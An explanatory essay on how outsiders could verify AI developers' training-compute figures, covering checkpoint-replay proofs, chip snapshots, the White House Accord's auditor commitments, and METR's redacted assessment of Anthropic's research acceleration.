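This check also requires the developer to say where and for how long the run took place, which few now do. Without that information, the only upper limit on the figure is the developer's total capacity, which is too high to be much use. A data centre's heat can't be traced to one of the many jobs running inside, whereas atmospheric scientists could detect undeclared CFC-11 because the world's air mixes emissions from every factory.

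### Proving what a training run used

Computer scientists have proposed that developers prove their figures by letting someone repeat small parts of the training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe a version in which the developer keeps the training data and code, and saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. A verifier picks some of the intervals, trains the model from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint. If they match, the verifier knows the size of the model and the text it processed in that interval, and can count the operations.

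The amount of computation needed for a check depends on how many intervals the verifier repeats. If a tenth of the intervals in a record were false, ten random checks would find at least one of them 65% of the time, and 30 checks would do so 96% of the time. In a record of a thousand intervals, 30 checks would repeat only 3% of the work. For a run the size of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, however, 3% is about 6e23 FLOP, as much as DeepMind used to train Gopher. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different chips, so the verifier has to accept near matches and set a limit on how far results may differ.

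Confirming one run doesn't show what else the developer's chips were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are working on that inspectors can read later. The developer would then have to account for each snapshot with the records of a training run. Inspectors would also track who owns the chips to know which ones to examine.

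*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely separate approaches to verification that governments could combine. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. For now, regulators can use whistleblowers and interviews, but they cannot obtain a tested technical proof of a training compute figure.

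These methods would also require someone to handle a developer's model and data, which are far more sensitive than the compute total. That seems excessive for a trend chart, but it could be worthwhile for a treaty that limited training runs, which is what most of this research is meant for.

### Auditors and the White House Accord

An auditor with access to a developer's logs could check a compute figure much more simply. In September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

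None of these reported terms covers training compute, parameters or dataset size. Internal controls are a company's own procedures for managing risk, and the standards could in principle require accurate records of training runs, because a company can't enforce a limit on training runs without counting them. But the companies, which choose their own auditors, are due to hire them before the standards exist, so nobody yet knows what the auditors will examine.

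Even if the audits cover training figures, the public may not see the results. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House said in August it had no plans to publish a separate framework for vetting new models, and that it shared the details only with selected companies. An auditor could still give outsiders useful information without publishing any secrets. For example, it could state that a developer's confidentially filed compute figure was accurate to within 30%, or that the developer's largest run had grown by between 2x and 3x in a year.

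### METR's access to Anthropic

The nonprofit METR's work at Anthropic is a recent example of what an outsider can learn under confidentiality and how much of it becomes public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on training compute and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

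METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Some of the points behind that estimate are unreleased models with labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4" instead of names. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, a reader could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos models and otherwise improved at the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

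A reader who posts as dprkay redrew the chart several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). One version, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the points well. dprkay guessed from the timing and the high score that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos family. dprkay also took Model 2 and another unnamed model for different versions of public models, because their dates match and their scores are within two points. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2's existence in August and said it had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

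Readers could test how much METR's estimate depends on its choices, and METR did some of this itself. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Readers could also compare the public models' scores with Epoch AI's, but they could not check any score for an unnamed model or learn how Anthropic had trained it.

The stronger evidence is not on the chart. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information, and it lists in general terms what is missing. In one interview quoted by dprkay, a researcher's preferred explanation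 for the speed-up appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

METR has seen the figures and makes one public statement about training compute. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The statement includes no number, but outsiders can learn something from it about the direction of Anthropic's compute trend that they could not have worked out from Epoch's estimates.

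Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a speed-up above two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have informed readers better.

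In May 2026 METR also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey (METR, 2026). But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One member of METR's Anthropic team had turned down a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. After a 2025 review, METR wrote that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the process.

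Developers decide each time whether to grant such access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK's AI Security Institute its usual chance to test the model first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how the company divides its compute between improving models and making them safe.

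A dispute that followed METR's report turned on other compute figures that the public lacks. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. The argument uses a model in which progress depends on both:

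progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it only 1.46-fold. Anthropic has the numbers needed to check whether research compute grew at the same rate as AI's help.
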